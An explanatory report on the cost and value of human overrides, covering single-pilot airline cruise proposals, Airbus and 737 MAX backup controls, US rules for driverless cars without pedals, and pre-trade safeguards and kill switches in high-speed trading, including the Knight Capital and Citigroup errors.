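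Almost everyone who flew the A350 simulator worried about losing the second pilot's cross-check. One pilot, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The pilots discovered it only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable steps, such as whether a pilot has followed a procedure, but Rutten and colleagues found no replacement for a second pilot's judgement in unexpected situations.

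The researchers concluded that equivalence "can currently not be demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems that would support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work against several of the risks.

The researchers also expected little economic benefit. Airlines and manufacturers would have to pay for new automation, procedures and training, and airlines would still pay pilots their full salary while they slept. Savings would depend on regulators letting crews stay on duty longer, and the researchers found no sign that regulators intended to. Without that change, the proposal would weaken the human override and save almost no money.

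### The case for and against

The manufacturers argue that existing cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise, and that new systems and training can cover the rest. According to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flights with a single pilot from takeoff to landing, Airbus said in 2022 that the design should cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload, help with failures and errors, and allow a safe toilet break. Some aircraft can already descend by themselves after losing cabin pressure, or land themselves if the pilot cannot. The arrangement would also give pilots more chances to sleep, although the researchers could not tell whether pilots would be better rested.

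Pilots' unions see the cruise proposal as an attempt to cut labour costs. *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article by Freeze in ALPA's magazine from about 2022, describes an Eastern Airlines DC-9 that rolled sharply just after takeoff in 1984 because a thrust reverser had opened by itself. The two pilots landed safely, although no procedure covered the situation. The incident is a good argument against flying a whole trip with one pilot, but a weaker one against the cruise proposal, under which both pilots would have been at the controls during the climb.

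The most direct evidence in the debate for what a second pilot does comes from cases of pilot incapacitation. In the 1980s, according to US accident data cited in the companion study, a pilot became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison is rough, since charter aircraft are smaller and accident records may miss cases where a lone pilot recovered in time.

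### Why the answers differed

The engineer mostly performed tasks that designers could give to a machine or to the pilots. He may also have helped as a lookout or an extra check, but without him the two pilots could still check each other, and one could take over if the other collapsed. The 1981 task force found that pilots had managed such takeovers in crews of both two and three, which was a good reason not to require a third person. This finding doesn't support single-pilot flying, because every takeover needed a second pilot. A lone pilot who reviews his own decision is also likely to repeat the mistake that led to it, as Ghanem's covariance term describes.

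There was also more evidence about flying jets without an engineer than there is about flying large airliners with one pilot. By 1981 two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, often while three-person crews flew similar routes. Nobody can collect a record like that for solo cruising in large airliners while the rules forbid it. Small business jets fly with one pilot, but regulators accept lower safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

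The burden of proof had also moved between 1981 and 2025. The legal test in 1981 was whether two pilots were sufficient for safe operation, and the task force answered it largely by comparing two-pilot crews with three-person crews. It found no reliable difference and accepted the smaller crew, so in practice the unions had to show that a third person helped. In 2025 the manufacturers had to show that removing a person did no harm, and each unanswered question counted against them. The 1981 accident figures alone might not have met that standard, since they could not rule out a crew-related accident rate 1.4 times as high with the smaller crew. The task force could also draw on more than 1,000 hours of flight tests in the aircraft it was judging, while the European researchers had not been shown the cockpit they had to judge.

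### Where things stood in late 2026

EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefit on ordinary two-pilot flights first. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

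That same month the US regulator, the FAA, withdrew an exemption that had let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). It was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). These jets are small, but the FAA had certified them under the same part of its rules as airliners.

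The manufacturers were still pursuing their proposal in December 2026, with support from some airlines, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The ITF, a global federation of transport unions, was joining the pilots' campaign against it, along with cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers.

EASA's plan would fill some of the gaps in the evidence. Two-pilot flights can show how quickly a monitoring system detects a drowsy pilot and how often it raises a false alarm, with the other pilot as a backup if it fails. But how well a pilot who has just woken up takes over an aircraft in trouble cannot be learned from these flights.

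## What happens to backup controls in cockpits and driverless cars?

An airline has to pay a second pilot, while a backup control mostly adds weight and parts and takes up space. Designers can also change hardware without removing it. Airbus replaced the steel cables of its backup flight controls with electrical wires, and Boeing merged the functions of two switches on the 737 MAX. Some makers of driverless cars leave out the steering wheel and pedals, and US regulators are rewriting their rules to allow it.

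### Airbus replaces the cables

In older airliners, steel cables run from the pilots' controls towards the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilots' movements and send electrical commands to the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. Five computers of two different designs control its pitch and roll, so a design fault in one type won't necessarily disable the other.

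Airbus still kept a mechanical backup. If all five computers fail, the pilots can raise or lower the nose with a trim wheel connected by cable to the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). They can turn the aircraft with the rudder pedals, which also work by cable. Both need hydraulic pressure but no electricity. The backup is meant to keep the aircraft steady while the crew restart the computers. Flying this way for long would be awkward, since the trim wheel acts slowly and the pilots have to bank the aircraft with its rudder.

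The A340-600, which entered service in 2002, kept the trim wheel but had an electrical backup for the rudder instead of cables. The A380 followed in 2007 with no mechanical link. Instead, a small control unit with its own power supply, separate from the main computers, carries commands from the pilots' ordinary sidesticks and pedals to some of the control surfaces. Airbus also dropped one of the usual three hydraulic circuits and gave some actuators their own electric pumps, so those actuators keep working if both remaining circuits fail. These changes made the aircraft lighter and left mechanics with fewer cables to inspect and adjust.

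In the break-even model, the cost of the override fell and the pilots' chance of success probably rose, because in an emergency they use the same stick they use every day. New controls are not always easier to use. The US Navy, for example, went back to physical throttles on some ships after trying touchscreens. An electrical backup needs separate electronics and power, because its main risk is that one electrical fault could disable both the backup and the computers it is meant to replace. Pilots almost never lose every main computer, so airline records provide little evidence about which kind of backup is safer.

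### The switches on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 still has cables between the pilots' control columns and the tail. An electric motor adjusts the stabiliser, either automatically or when a pilot presses a thumb switch on the control wheel. If the motor runs when it shouldn't, the pilots can disconnect it with two cutout switches on the central console.

On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, one of these switches cut off only the automatic commands, so a pilot who used it alone could still adjust the stabiliser with the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch cut off both the automatic commands and the thumb switches, so a pilot who stopped the automation had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

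The difference mattered because of MCAS, software new to the MAX that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The Lion Air crew did not use the cutout switches, although a different crew had used them on the same aircraft the evening before and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them, but by then their aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, which made the handwheel very hard to turn, and they could not correct the trim. More than two minutes later, the flight recorder registered brief electric commands from the thumb switches. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

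The recorder did not log the position of the cutout switches. The stabiliser did not respond to an automatic command, so investigators inferred that the crew had switched the motor off. The stabiliser later moved again, so they inferred that the crew had switched the motor back on.

The older switches might not have saved the flight. They would have let the crew stop MCAS and keep the thumb switches, but only if the pilots knew that the two cutout switches had separate functions and departed from Boeing's procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure called for using both cutout switches on both generations of the aircraft, which on the older one would have disabled the thumb switches as well.

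In its September 2020 report on the MAX, the US House transportation committee documented how much Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed it. Minutes from 2013 show that Boeing employees worried regulators might demand more certification work and training if they presented MCAS as a new function. Boeing later obtained the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

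There is less evidence that this aim shaped the hardware. A Boeing engineer alleged in an internal complaint that managers had rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed readings partly because of its cost and its effect on training. For the cutout switches, a link with training is only a guess. A simpler explanation is that separate functions looked redundant because the procedure always used both switches together. If so, Boeing gave up an option whose value became clear only in a failure the procedure was not written for.

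### US rules for cars that nobody drives

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US safety standards for new cars, and many of them assume a human driver. The 1995 brake standard, for example, requires a foot pedal. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changing several of these standards for cars without "manually operated driving controls". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), which deals with the gear display, defines these as controls that an occupant could use for sustained steering or speed control, whether or not anyone is using them.

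| Equipment | Car with manual controls | Car without them, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Gear display | Required, in the driver's view | Not required |
| Windshield wipers and defroster | Required | Not required |
| Main brake | Foot pedal | On-board system, no pedal |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control | On-board system, no hand or foot control |
| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat |

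Under NHTSA's proposal, the brakes would have to be as good as before. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that NHTSA would measure stopping distance from when the electronic command is sent, rather than from when a foot presses the pedal, as it does now. The car also could not depend on a braking signal that only someone outside it can send.

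A car could pass this test and still fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the test starts only once the software has given the command. Covington (2026), another law firm, notes that NHTSA treats the software's decisions as a separate question. The agency has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme that would have offered companies possible exemptions in return for reporting on their driverless cars, and it is still developing a standard for the software's decisions. If the current proposals take effect first, carmakers will be able to remove the driver's controls before any federal test shows how well the software drives.

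### When keeping a control costs more than removing it

Until the new rules take effect, carmakers have a legal reason to keep the controls. Fully driverless cars need no approval from NHTSA if they have the required human controls (Carrier Management, 2026). A company that leaves them out must normally apply for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has kept its steering wheels and pedals and so needs no exemption (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). General Motors gave up its Origin, a driverless car without some manual controls, in 2024 partly because it could not tell what regulators would allow, according to Bloomberg News' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

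The proposals would reverse this incentive. NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with manual driving controls must still meet every existing requirement, even if software does all the driving. A company that kept a steering wheel for emergencies would therefore also have to install the gear display, the wipers and the defroster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wheel, column and pedals add $500 to the cost of a car, the other equipment that comes with them adds $700, and the ability to take over is worth $800 over the car's life. The controls alone would be worth keeping, but with the other equipment they cost $1,200, so the company does better to remove everything. The $400 difference would be smaller if the company planned to fit wipers anyway, which NHTSA thinks some companies may do so that passengers can see out.

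Treating the equipment as a package makes sense, because a person who takes the wheel in a storm must see through the windshield. But a firefighter who needs to move a car ten metres at walking pace could manage without a defroster that meets the federal standard. NHTSA could have written separate, lighter requirements for controls that work only at low speed. On a plain reading of the definition, a stop button would not trigger the other requirements, because nobody can use it for sustained control of speed. The proposals therefore make takeover controls expensive to keep but leave companies free to add a stop control.

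NHTSA does not estimate how much dropping the gear display would save per vehicle. It says it cannot tell how many vehicles the change would affect, and costs based on ordinary cars might not apply to designs this different. It also believes that, without the change, companies would apply for exemptions and still not install the display. If so, the rule would mainly spare them the trouble and limits of an exemption, and the price of a small screen would matter little. NHTSA (2026) does expect savings on parts and labour from the wiper and defroster proposal.

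### Can an unused control be dangerous?

A brake pedal in a driverless car is within reach of people who are not watching the road. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the risk that a passenger presses it by accident and overrides the software. Crowell, another law firm, adds that someone might do so on purpose. A child playing with the pedals or a drunk passenger who grabs the wheel on a highway could cause a crash that the software would have avoided, so keeping these controls carries a risk even if the hardware costs nothing.

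Passengers are also poorly placed to help. Someone reading a message is unlikely to notice a danger in time to act, and some passengers cannot drive at all. Covington reports that the American Foundation for the Blind was among the groups that supported an application by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to operate cars without manual controls.

The argument applies best to pedals and wheels that work at all times. It applies less if a company locks them while the car is moving, or makes them work only after its staff or an emergency worker releases them. It also applies less to a button that signals the software to pull over, because the software would still control where and how the car stops. Neither law firm gives figures for how often passengers interfere, so the size of the danger is unknown.

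If the pedal is removed, passengers may still want a way to stop the car. Sidley points to a footnote in which NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell a driverless car to stop, or how the car should respond. For now the agency would rely on its power to act against safety defects, and it plans to address the question in later performance standards. Until then, companies can choose different ways for passengers to stop the car, and a passenger may have to learn a new one for each make.

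### Moving a stalled car

A passenger might want to brake a moving car, but police officers and firefighters need a way to move one that has stopped in the wrong place. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

A driverless car can block a fire engine even if it has a steering wheel, and all of the thousands of cars Waymo already had on the road had one. The wheel becomes useful once someone can open the door and get the software to hand over control. An officer can then drive the car out of the way. Without a wheel, the car has to move itself, perhaps with help from the company's remote staff, or a truck has to tow it. Remote help takes time, and it may not work at all if the car has lost its connection or the software has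 failed.

To stop cars rolling away, the brake proposal would require a parking brake to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a loss of power cannot release it, and to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope. But if a car loses power with the brake on and has no hand release, a group of firefighters could not simply push it aside. Carmakers could add a release, but the proposal would no longer require a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

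The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run driver licensing and vehicle enforcement in the United States and Canada, wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency workers. AAMVA (2026) argues that such controls have long let emergency workers handle vehicles safely, and that the risk is greatest when a vehicle stops working. Before the agency stops requiring a brake pedal, AAMVA wants it to settle how the on-board brakes and any passenger stop control will work together.

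Its concern is sound, but a brake pedal would not be enough, because a firefighter who wants to move a car must also release the parking brake and steer. A small low-speed controller, kept locked away or carried by emergency crews, might make this possible without putting a wheel within passengers' reach. NHTSA's definition covers controls placed where an occupant can use them, and it is unclear whether a removable controller would count. If it did, the car would again need all the equipment that a driver needs.

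The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions whose members include drivers and emergency workers, goes further in *NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments* (2026). It asks NHTSA to withdraw the brake proposal and to set enforceable standards for driverless vehicles before companies deploy them. Like the pilots' unions, the federation has jobs to protect as well as safety, and it says that some forms of transport will always need a human operator. Its argument for setting standards first holds regardless of its interest in jobs, because a company can show that its brakes work long before anyone can show that its software will use them at the right time.

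Covington reports that NHTSA staff planned to seek comments on new guidance about emergency workers and remote assistance. Guidance could describe a good arrangement, but unlike a safety standard, it would not bind companies.

### On the road before the rules are final

In early December 2026 the law still required cars to have a brake pedal. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on final rules, which he hoped to issue soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By then the agency had proposed changes to six standards and begun trial runs of its planned driving test, in which cars from several companies faced staged traffic at an intersection.

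Two companies were already carrying passengers in cars without a steering wheel or pedals, but had taken different legal routes. Zoox had applied for an exemption from parts of eight safety standards, including those for brakes and mirrors. NHTSA granted it in July 2026 on the basis that the car was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Funk (2026) writes in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that Zoox's owner, Amazon, hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year.

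This is close to the "equivalent level of safety" test that European researchers applied to cruise flight with one pilot. NHTSA assesses the car as a whole, so better driving by the software can make up for the loss of the brake pedal. The exemption also lets NHTSA control the rollout in stages, because Zoox needs an operational authorisation that the agency can expand as the technology develops. Zoox had recently recalled its software because of how the cars handled heavy smoke, in which firefighters are likely to encounter them.

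Tesla certified that its two-seat Cybercab met all applicable federal standards rather than asking for an exemption, and it began commercial service with a small number of the cars in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The audit will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver. If Tesla's reasoning holds, a company may not need the new rules to leave out the brake pedal; otherwise, the cars already on the road may violate the brake standard.

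Outsiders cannot yet judge that reasoning. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its reply contains no information. Meanwhile, the company has extended the service to Dallas and plans to start in Miami on December 10. It aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the final rules or the audit then led to a demand for manual controls, Tesla would have to add them to finished cars, which would almost certainly cost more than including them during production.

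## How did the race for speed weaken trading safeguards?

The main drawback of a safeguard in electronic trading is delay, because software has to examine each order before sending it on. The delay may last only a few microseconds (millionths of a second), but some trading firms have dropped safeguards to avoid it.

### The path of an order

Until the early 2000s, most orders on US exchanges travelled by telephone and paper. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), people looked at each order at every step and could judge from the market price whether it contained a mistake. Their job was to process orders, but any of them could also stop one, and that override disappeared as a side effect when software took over the processing.

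An electronic order starts in a trading firm's software and passes to a broker, which is financially responsible for its customers' trades. The broker sends it to an exchange, where a computer called the matching engine pairs buyers with sellers, and a clearinghouse then settles the trade. The firm, the broker and the exchange can each run pre-trade checks, which reject a bad order before it reaches the matching engine. A check might cap the size of an order, reject one priced far from the market, limit how many orders a firm can send per second, or block a firm whose positions or losses have grown too large.

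Pre-trade checks run automatically, but people set the limits and decide what to do when an order breaches one. The main human override is the kill switch, which blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting in the market. It cannot undo completed trades.

Some customers bypass their broker's computers and send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification. Traders call this "naked" access when nothing checks the orders before they reach the exchange.

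### What a microsecond is worth

If a firm is offering to sell 10,000 shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.02, it hurries to cancel the offer while several other firms hurry to buy. If the first buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, that buyer gains $200 and the others get nothing. A firm that is a microsecond late loses the whole $200, and such races recur throughout the day.

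The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) reports that many firms rented space for their servers next to the matching engine, because every 100 miles of distance adds about a millisecond. At that rate, a check that takes ten microseconds delays an order as much as moving the server a mile further away.

The futures broker MF Global removed trade limits from some of its systems to make them faster, and in February 2008 a rogue trader lost $141.5 million through a terminal meant for major customers. The missing limits were one of several failures in the company's risk systems.

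### What the Chicago Fed heard from the industry

Researchers at the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 firms and specialists, including exchanges, brokers, technology vendors and proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems ran fewer pre-trade checks on some strategies than on others. They said they did this to reduce latency.

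Algorithms had gone out of control at two-thirds of the proprietary firms in the study, at two of the four brokers that gave customers direct access, and at every exchange. The samples were small, and the industry had no agreed definition of "out of control". One exchange had seen no case since 2008, when an algorithm traded with itself 10,000 times. Another counted runaway algorithms or obvious errors every day in rarely traded options. The researchers did not compare firms that ran many checks with firms that ran few, so the study cannot show how many of these incidents were caused by missing checks.

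Better checks would not have prevented every case of an algorithm running out of control. One trading firm added checks after such an incident, but a bug introduced while fixing the original error caused another. A few firms said they sometimes changed old code and had it trading within minutes.

A risk control can look useless even while it is preventing losses. *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) describes a trading firm that was selling itself to a competitor in October 2008. As part of a test, the competitor asked the firm to turn off its risk controls near the market close. The controls had been blocking a fault that nobody had noticed. With the controls off, the system bought $17–18 million of securities in the 20 seconds before the close and the 20 seconds after it. The firm could not put up the money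 to cover them and had to stop trading, and its broker had to take over the positions.

### Everyone relied on someone else

Bad orders could be caught at three points, but some trading firms and brokers relied entirely on the exchange. Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, found that the exchanges were poorly placed to carry that responsibility. All five exchanges they studied limited order size and the number of messages a firm could send, but only one offered limits on a firm's position during the day, and those were optional. Exchange staff pointed out that a firm selling a huge amount on their exchange might be buying the same amount on another.

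Some exchanges let firms set their own limits, and staff at one said that most market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) set theirs so wide that they gave no protection. Staff at another exchange considered credit risk the clearinghouse's responsibility. Similarly, at the plant described earlier, each of two departments considered its own override dispensable because the other had one. The trading parties, though, often did not know how good each other's checks were.

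Kill switches were just as uneven. Three of the five exchanges offered some kind of kill switch, in some cases only to certain users. A broker told the researchers that one of the largest US share-trading venues had none, so a firm that needed to stop trading and cancel its orders had to telephone or send a fax, in which time an algorithm can send thousands of orders.

### A rule for every broker

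Competition made it hard for careful brokers to keep their checks in place. One told Clark and Ranjan that it had lost customers to brokers offering naked or lightly checked access. This is the trap shown in the payoff table for rival firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, warned in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that brokers who had refused to offer naked access might have to start. It cited an estimate that such access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading.

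The regulation, Rule 15c3-5, ended naked access in 2011. Brokers must now run automatic checks before any order reaches an exchange, including orders from customers with direct access and orders for the broker's own account. The checks must catch apparent errors and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, although it may assign specific ones to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. The broker must review the system each year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

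To show why checks had to come before the trade, the SEC imagined a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

After the SEC announced the rule, another broker gained customers who previously had naked access elsewhere. These customers looked for other benefits, such as connections to more exchanges around the world, because every broker would have to check their orders. However, brokers could still compete on the speed of their checks, and the rule lets each one choose checks that are "reasonably designed" for its business.

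A check at the exchange treats firms more equally. Suppose firm A's orders reach the exchange two microseconds before firm B's, and a check takes five microseconds. If only A runs the check, its orders arrive three microseconds after B's. If the exchange checks both firms' orders, A keeps its two-microsecond lead, so neither firm gains by skipping the check. Several firms asked the SEC to give exchanges this job. The SEC kept the main responsibility with brokers but let them use exchange checks as part of their compliance.

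An exchange that delays all its traders equally still competes with other exchanges. If it adds slow checks, traders may move to an exchange with faster ones. Some of the exchange staff interviewed worried about losing firms to less strict markets abroad, particularly in Asia.

### Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, nearly went bankrupt. Early reports put its loss at $440 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), puts the final loss at more than $460 million.

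The fault was in an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once it had filled the full order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of its software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on August 1. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. When the programme began, seven servers processed the orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter that would have stopped it was no longer there. In handling 212 small customer orders that used the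 setting, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the software sending the orders, so exceeding it did not stop them. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

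Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and the unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so orders arriving there activated Power Peg as well.

The pressure for speed explains only part of this. A second technician's check of the installation and a rule for when to disconnect would not have slowed trading. A comparison of orders entering and leaving the system, which the SEC also found missing, could have run alongside the trading. Speed mattered more because it made an ordinary installation mistake so expensive before anyone understood it.

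Knight bore the $460 million loss itself and had not pushed the risk onto outsiders. Some other traders got worse prices during those 45 minutes, but others got better ones. Knight had not considered that this system might malfunction. In its compliance review, it listed the controls it had and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not look for missing ones. After a different error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that problem without looking for others.

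The Chicago Fed suggested that a kill switch, a cap on the number of orders, or limits on positions and losses might have contained the damage. Knight already had a loss limit in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically if they lost too much. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under Rule 15c3-5. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the company.

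### What checks cost in money and time

The SEC estimated that complying with the rule would cost the industry about $113 million a year, or some $82,000 for each of 1,375 brokers. Preventing one loss as large as Knight's every four years would cover that cost. Firms that commented on the proposal estimated that the technology alone would cost a broker between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. If every broker paid $1 million a year, the rule would have to prevent about three such losses annually to cover its cost. The SEC replied that most brokers already had suitable systems and would pay far less. It also expected benefits not counted here, above all a lower risk that one firm's error would spread through the market.

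The SEC admitted that the rule would add latency as well, but there is little public evidence of how much. Markets Media, a trade publication, describes the effect as "near-zero" on chips whose circuits a firm can configure for a single task. Those chips weaken the case for skipping checks, but "near-zero" is imprecise, and a small delay can still decide a race.

Faster hardware also does not guarantee good checks. An industry figure quoted by Markets Media worries that firms will keep their checks as quick, and therefore as simple, as possible. Comparing an order with a fixed size limit is easy. Calculating a customer's total exposure requires combining data from several exchanges, and one broker in the Chicago Fed study had chosen an inexpensive system that took five to six minutes to do it. A firm that runs only the quick checks may stop one enormous order but miss thousands of small ones.

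### Kill switches in law

European rules go further than American ones in requiring a human override. Since January 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately, at every trading venue they use. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. If a pre-trade check blocks an order, the firm may override the check only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

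If kill switches had been required, some firms would not have had to telephone or send a fax to stop trading, but Knight's technicians would still have had to work out when to use one.

In 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed something similar in Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The plan would have required pre-trade checks and a way to cancel orders in an emergency, and set standards for testing algorithms. Trading firms objected strongly to another part, which would have given the agency access to their source code without a subpoena. The agency withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted three broad principles in its place. These require futures exchanges to put all electronic orders through pre-trade checks, which delay every firm on an exchange equally, but let the exchanges decide most of the details.

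Rule 15c3-5 is still in force. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025) summarises a September 2025 notice that continued the rule's record-keeping requirements, including the chief executive's yearly certification. Some of the old weaknesses also remain. In its 2025 oversight report, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, described brokers that used checks supplied by vendors or exchanges without understanding how they worked. It also found firms without adequate procedures for approving changes to limits during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases ended. A temporary increase that is never reversed bypasses the original limit, even though the software still shows the check as running.

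### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices briefly fell sharply.

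Before the order went out, the trader saw a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. He could dismiss them all without reading them. The pop-up served as an approval prompt, but it had too much text and didn't clearly state the order's total value, the fact he most needed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also criticised Citigroup for having no hard block, a limit the trader could not override, that would have rejected the whole order. The bank's real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate its alerts.

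In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Latency had little to do with this failure. The order was meant to take all day, so a pause for a colleague to confirm it would have made almost no difference. A hard block can stop a large but genuine order, the equivalent of a spurious trip, so a trader may need some way round it. That drawback is minor compared with letting through an order thousands of times larger than intended.

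### When the trading floor closed

Automatic checks and kill switches replace human judgement only in stopping errors. People on a trading floor also negotiate and pass on information. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still used floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). On March 23, 2020, it closed its floor because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically, which gave researchers a chance to measure what happens without floor traders.

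Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, estimated the closure's effect by comparing the change in trading quality for affected stocks with the change for a control group over the same period. They found that the affected stocks had wider spreads between the prices at which traders will buy and sell, and larger pricing errors. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, also reported higher volatility. The effects were strongest around the auctions that open and close the trading day.

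The floor reopened in stages, starting on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Brogaard and colleagues compared two partial reopenings to look for a cause. Their results suggest that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. A similar pattern had appeared when the NYSE automated more of its trading between October 2006 and January 2007. The floor's share of volume fell from 15% to 11%, while trading costs and short-lived price swings increased.

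The comparison with a control group removes the pandemic's effects that were common to all stocks, but not any that hit NYSE stocks harder. The floor also closed during one of the most turbulent months in market history, when human judgement may have been unusually valuable. The study is therefore good evidence that people helped in a crisis, but weaker evidence that they are worth their wages when markets are calm.

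In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) found that the closing auction improved during the same floor closure. This auction accounts for over a tenth of daily trading, and floor brokers had almost exclusive access to it in its last ten minutes. The later version of the paper reports that closing prices were more likely to reverse afterwards on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that does not allow such late orders. Large last-minute imbalances between buyers and sellers explained the stronger reversals, particularly in stocks where floor brokers charged relatively high fees.

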